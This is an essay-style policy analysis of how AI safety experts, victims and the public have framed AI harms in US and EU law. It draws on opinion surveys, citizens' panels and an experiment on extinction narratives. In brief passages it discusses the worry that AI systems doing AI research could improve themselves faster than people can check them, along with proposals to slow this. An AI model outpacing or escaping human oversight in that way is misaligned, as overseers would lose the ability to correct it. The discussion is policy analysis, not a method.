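American legislators have also acted against AI harms that the safety community did not lead on. Congress's early provisions on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) mostly ordered research into detecting them. In 2023 and 2024, teenage girls whose classmates had used AI to make naked pictures of them began to speak publicly, as did their parents. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

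Experts had still prepared the legal category. *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, argued for making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Covering sexual deepfakes required only a small extension of that idea, and the resulting law does not depend on how a model works or how much computation trained it. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which Franks leads, welcomed the new crime but warned that people could abuse the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material. Congress kept the rule anyway. Legal experts supplied the definition, but victims got it onto the agenda and politicians chose which parts of the experts' advice to follow.

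Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or a romantic partner, came to lawmakers' attention through lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death. Both families' lawyers described the chatbots as defective products whose makers had failed to warn families. Parents repeated that account to a U.S. Senate committee in September, and in October California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

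SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages, whereas only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the frontier-model law Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. The same legislature passed both laws in the same session, so differences in politics or state capacity cannot explain why only SB 243 lets families sue. The most likely reason is that families and their lawyers had framed the harm behind SB 243 as an injury to a person, while safety experts had framed the harm behind SB 53 as a risk to manage.

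This supports the idea that frames shape law, but not the idea that experts must supply them. The parents' influence also had limits. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably harm them, saying it could amount to a ban on children's use of such products.

Republicans who dismissed "AI safety" as a cover for regulation have been willing to regulate the same companies in the name of protecting children. The American Action Forum lists a CHATBOT Act by Cruz among the bills before the Senate. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, defends the states' AI laws against the Trump administration's complaint that they form a confusing patchwork, and calls them a guide to what Americans want.

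### What the EU postponed

In the EU, the safety experts' part of the law, the duties on general-purpose models, has been more durable than the rules on high-risk systems. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay both for two years. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying only the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the member states failed to agree after 12 hours of talks on 28 April 2026, as AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) records, but they later agreed, so the high-risk rules will start 16 months late. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place and on schedule.

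Simpler reasons than the experts' framing explain much of the difference in how the rules on frontier models and the high-risk rules were treated. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for months when the Commission made its proposal, so suspending them would have meant withdrawing a law in force. The strictest of these duties fall on a handful of companies, mostly American, while the high-risk rules fall on thousands of European firms, whose governments had to approve the change.

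The Commission's reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The experts probably had some indirect effect, because a narrow definition of risk made a rule easier to finish and therefore harder to postpone. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs finished the code of practice in under a year, so model providers knew how to comply. The committees writing standards for high-risk systems had to cover a much wider subject, from exam marking to border control, and missed their deadlines.

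### Proposals to slow automated research

The newest attempt to get experts' framing into law concerns AI that does AI research. The safety community has long worried that such systems could improve themselves faster than people can check them. Its 2023 letter asking companies to pause development got headlines but, as Frazier observed a year later, did nothing to slow the technology. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to control the speed of automated AI development.

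Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

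David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Leicht noted that opponents had made the same accusation against earlier proposals for compulsory testing, because the tests matched the leading developers' own safety agendas. By Wei and colleagues' stricter standard, the accusation is fair only if the rules would harm the public.

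The waiting period doesn't fit this explanation well. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and uses each one to build the next. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 255 days, so the company gets about 1.4 new models a year instead of two. A rival 60 days behind that follows the same rule stays 60 days behind, while a rival exempt from it, perhaps in another country, would soon overtake the company. The rule gives the leader no advantage over any rival and could make it lose its lead.

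The other parts of the plan are easier to criticise. If testing, assessments and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 4 per cent. Somebody would also have to define a "much stronger" model and choose which tests count, and the people best qualified to do so mostly work for the leading companies or have worked with them. A legislature could answer both objections by exempting smaller developers, as California and New York did with their heaviest duties, and by having a public body write the tests.

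The plan was still a proposal in early December 2026. Its supporters have more of what Haas thought experts needed than they had in 2023, including METR's measurement of the acceleration at Anthropic. The heads of the leading companies also support it, which makes Sacks's accusation easier to believe.

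## What expert framing does to public legitimacy

If Congress adopted Amodei's plan, Americans would live under rules proposed by the head of an AI company and applied mostly by evaluators from a fairly small community. Americans might still have good reason to accept those rules. Public legitimacy means both people's acceptance of a rule that affects them and their grounds for accepting it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two such grounds in *Governing in Europe* (1999).

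### Taking part and getting results

A decision has input legitimacy when people have reason to accept it because they, or representatives they can vote out, made it. It has output legitimacy when they have reason to accept it because it solves a problem they share. For example, hardly anyone votes on interest rates, but most people put up with a central bank's authority as long as prices stay fairly stable. Scharpf applied this distinction to the European Union, where voters had little direct influence. He thought good results could justify its decisions only where people's interests mostly coincided, and that a policy that takes from some people to give to others needs an elected majority behind it.

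Output legitimacy works well for preventing an AI-assisted epidemic, because almost nobody wants one, but not for letting companies train models on novelists' work without asking them, because the companies gain at the novelists' expense.

Experts who frame a risk also influence what counts as success. A regulator that counted only weapons incidents could report complete success in a year when chatbots had harmed thousands of teenagers. That record would not be evidence that the regulator was right to concentrate on weapons.

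Rules against rare catastrophes are also hard to judge by their results. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a law halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95 per cent with the law and 90 per cent without it. After ten years without a catastrophe, voters would have learned almost nothing about whether the law worked. Since its results can't earn it much public acceptance, people have to accept it either because they had a say in it or because they trust the experts who recommended it.

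### The case for expert framing

One reason to let experts frame the problem is speed. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. ChatGPT appeared during that time, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European specialists in AI policy in mid-2024. Of those who answered the question, 81 per cent thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One of them said that democracies decide slowly because they have to consult every group in society.

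The public also seems to underestimate the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, members of the American public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. One question asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

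Another question asked how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the public's median forecast was three hours. AI passed that forecast before the survey closed, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May at three hours and six minutes. The experts had forecast only 3.4 hours, so they too were probably expecting slower progress than they got.

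Complexity is a second reason, and it applies to present harms as much as to future ones. Some dangers don't enter politics until an expert describes them. No patient could have discovered the bias in the program that American hospitals used to choose people for extra care, and the protests against nuclear fallout depended partly on scientists' calculations.

Defenders of expert framing also don't have to claim that experts should make the decision. Legislators in Sacramento and Albany debated and voted on their frontier-model bills. They were free to reject experts' advice, and voters can remove them. The public often agrees with the direction of that advice. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, found that about six in ten Americans worried more that their government would regulate AI too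 little than too much, as did 56 per cent of the AI experts surveyed.

### The case against it

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, set out the best-known objection in a 2003 essay, *Technologies of Humility*. She thought that the methods governments use to manage technology, such as risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis, focus on what experts already know and neglect what they don't. These methods also look neutral, so they can end a political argument before it starts, and they deal poorly with objections from outside their own assumptions. Jasanoff wanted officials to ask citizens what a technology is for, who might get hurt, who benefits, and how anyone would know.

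Applied to the retail chain's hiring model, Jasanoff's questions would include whether applicants want software to rank them at all and what the chain does with the money it saves. Engineers have no special authority on either point.

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that AI safety's mainly technical agenda was inadequate because AI's dangers also depend on the people and institutions that use it. Nelson had led the White House team behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They argued that a wider range of people should help set the field's priorities. A model that reliably obeys its operator, for example, may meet an engineer's standard for safety even if the public had no say in choosing that operator.

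People of every political opinion would rather avoid an engineered epidemic, so defenders of expert framing can argue that the question "on whose terms?" matters less for some risks than for others. But people who share that aim may still disagree about how much to spend on it, which researchers should lose access to a model, and whether a company or a public agency should judge the tests.

Experts are also an unusual group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 272 specialists MIT researchers consulted about AI's dangers. Of the 211 who stated their region, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, while three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 68 per cent were men. In the group's favour, only nine worked for a company that builds the most advanced models.

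The mix of people in an expert group can change what "the experts" appear to think. Among the AI experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The overall figure was 56 per cent, but it would have been about 50 per cent if half the experts had been women.

### What the two groups worry about

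The Pew survey is the best comparison of public and expert opinion on AI because Pew asked large samples of both groups the same questions. In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the population. Between August and October it surveyed 1,013 experts, whom it found in the programmes of 21 AI conferences on subjects from engineering to ethics. It did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession.

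One question asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Others asked how concerned people were about particular problems, and the table counts those who answered "extremely" or "very". The figure for major harm counts people who thought such harm extremely or very likely. It comes from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report.

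| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Thinks AI likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
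| Has little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

Experts and the public agree about bias and false information and disagree most about jobs. That disagreement matters for legitimacy because neither the state laws on frontier models nor the EU's list of four compulsory risks covers unemployment, so a citizen who worries mainly about losing a job would find little in them.

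The row on major harm counts against the argument that the public cannot see dangers that experts can. Americans were more likely than experts to expect major harm, and 46 per cent of the experts thought it unlikely. But respondents decided for themselves what "major harm" meant, and some may have had unemployment or war in mind. The experts were also mostly people who speak at AI conferences. Specialists in catastrophic risk would probably have given more pessimistic answers, so politicians can choose which experts to quote.

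Pew's list of worries did not include AI's help with weapons or loss of control over AI, so it cannot show how the public would rank the safety community's main concerns against its own.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about AI's overall effect on the United States. It found that 57.5 per cent of experts expected a positive effect, almost the same as in Pew's survey. Among the public the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in Pew's survey. The public figure is probably higher because the institute's panel consists largely of people who had been keen participants in earlier research, though the institute weights their answers to match the population. A large rise in optimism is less likely, since about half or more of every age group were still more concerned than excited when the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026.

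The institute's experts are also unusual. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute looks for those policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so its survey is a good guide to the advice governments are likely to hear. These experts were more pessimistic than Pew's about AI's effect on relationships, though the difference may come from the question asked. Some 68 per cent expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same as the public's 67 per cent.

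*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the public, 83 per cent rated AI's present effect on society as negative, compared with 46 per cent of the practitioners. The two groups worried about similar things, above all the reliability of information. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys, so the percentages are a poor guide to the views of Europeans in general.

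Loakman and Lin asked practitioners and the public whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Thirty-one per cent of practitioners said yes, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Practitioners may know more about how much data a model needs, but their careers would also benefit. In Scharpf's terms, good results cannot settle this kind of conflict of interest.

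Experts and the public can also agree that a problem exists but want different remedies. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported these too, but also a guaranteed job for everyone and a universal basic income. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists may have good reasons to oppose a job guarantee, such as its cost, that survey respondents have not had to consider. But if only economists describe the problem, legislators may never learn that the public supports larger remedies.

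### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the AI safety community often say that its warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

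Researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. They divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth, the control group, read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

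Participants then rated each kind of outcome on three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was how likely the problem was within ten years, and "impact" was how much it would matter if it happened. The researchers added likelihood and impact after the first study because they realised that the capability measure might mix the two.

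The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correcting for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests would produce three or four false positives by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

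| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

There is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would contain mostly negative numbers. Only one number there is negative, in the second study, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study was larger and found no such effect. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely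 to do so.

The experiments did not measure the effects of years of coverage, since participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. Most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard warnings about extinction by 2024.

A larger gap is that the researchers did not study legislators or funders. A participant could rate every risk highly, but a legislature has to divide limited time among them. If a committee has 12 hearing days for AI and gives four to extinction, its members may leave more worried about discrimination and still have spent only eight days on everything else. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same constraint. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which would force a choice, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

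In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Critics who think the distraction happens in committees and grant offices can accept all of the study's findings, but they need evidence of their own. The best candidates, such as the British institute that stopped working on bias when it took up "security", also have political explanations.

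Some advocates think messages about AI risk should reflect the public's priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms, such as losing work, damaged relationships or poor mental health. They work for campaign and policy organisations, which need messages that motivate people, and they may well be right about which ones do.

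The advice weakens legitimacy. If a campaign wins support by talking about jobs and then gets a law that tests models for weapons knowledge, its supporters get something different from what they endorsed. Their petition signatures would give the law little input legitimacy, and the supporters might feel cheated when the layoffs came anyway.

### Whose attention moves Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for evidence that officials respond to public concern about AI in Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019. The study used about 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to find posts about innovation, ethics or international competition, then checked whether one group's posts increased in the same weeks as another's.

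Congress posted about AI 6.7 times in an average week. When public posting rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but ordinary fluctuation, Congress made about 1.5 more posts, an increase of 22.4 per cent. The effect of Congress on public posting was only 2.4 per cent. The public's effect on Congress was 20.2 per cent for posts about innovation. The effects for ethics (13.1 per cent) and competition (3.7 per cent) could both be due to chance.

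Schiff had wondered whether the public would have a special influence on ethical questions, since ordinary people bear the consequences, and found that it did not. This does not mean that the public had less influence on ethics than on innovation. The effects were 0.26 posts per week for ethics and 0.46 for innovation, and the published significance levels imply a margin of error of nearly 0.4 on each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Congress posted about AI ethics only twice in a typical week, which is too little to measure a modest effect.

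Schiff also warns that the pattern does not prove cause, because the public and Congress may have reacted to the same events. People who used #AI in 2018 were hardly typical citizens. About 19 per cent of their posts mentioned innovation and only 5 per cent mentioned ethics, though more than half of Americans told Pew six years later that they were highly concerned about bias. People may worry about something without posting about it.

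Ethics took up almost none of Congress's AI posts at the start of 2017 and about half by the end of 2019, while its share of the public's posts rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Legislators must have picked up the subject somewhere other than the public. Schiff does not trace the source, but academics and campaign groups were then publishing a great deal about biased algorithms, and the *New York Times* was covering it. If they were the source, the AI ethics community set part of the agenda without waiting for the public to ask, much as critics accuse the safety community of doing.

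### Citizens' panels

Governments could involve the public directly by having a randomly chosen group of citizens question experts for several days and then make recommendations. Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel of 29 European specialists about this in a "Policy Delphi", a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements. Most of the panel came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and very few from industry. In the first round, 22 of them rated the prospect that the EU would set up citizens' panels or something similar for AI, giving it an average of 4.14 out of 5 for desirability and 2.82 for probability.

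A score of 2.82 is only slightly below neutral, so "improbable" is a little strong. The experts also ranked five priorities for AI governance. Citizen participation came last, but its average rank of 3.14 was close to the 2.81 for the top priority, making AI systems transparent, fair and trustworthy. Several respondents complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer. When the same experts chose the three biggest gaps in the EU's approach, ten of the 22 picked the lack of ways for citizens to take part, while only five picked too little emphasis on the safety of advanced models.

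Ojanen and colleagues think the low probability reflects time pressure and talk of a race, which makes slow methods look like a way to lose. The panel's pessimism may also be partly self-fulfilling, since five of the 22 respondents worked for the European Commission or the Parliament, which could set up citizens' panels. Members of that Parliament later complained that appointed experts had undone a choice the legislature had made in the AI Act. A citizens' panel would not have solved that problem unless someone had to consider its conclusions. One respondent made a similar point, arguing that governments first need procedures that can take in the results of public participation. Others warned of token exercises. Schiff mentions the term "participation-washing" for consultation that officials or companies hold mainly for show, perhaps to avoid stricter rules.

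A few deliberations have had traceable effects. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and health researchers in Manchester ran two citizens' juries of 18 people, each lasting five days. For four uses of AI, the jurors chose between more accurate systems and systems that explained their decisions better. They preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator's 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, tells organisations to take the context into account, which was the juries' main message. However, the guidance is not binding, and the regulator had chosen the question the jurors considered.

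Taiwan's government went further in 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes of famous people in online advertisements. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online to discuss what to do. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and to remove fraudulent ones. The evidence linking the discussion to the law comes mainly from Audrey Tang, who organised the exercise as digital minister. Fraud was already so unpopular that the legislature would probably have passed some law anyway, but the participants' broad agreement made it harder for the platforms to present the rules as censorship.

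Both groups dealt with harms they could easily picture, and officials had framed both problems before the citizens arrived. A harder test would give a random group of citizens a week with the evidence on loss of control and on job losses, then ask them which deserves a law first.
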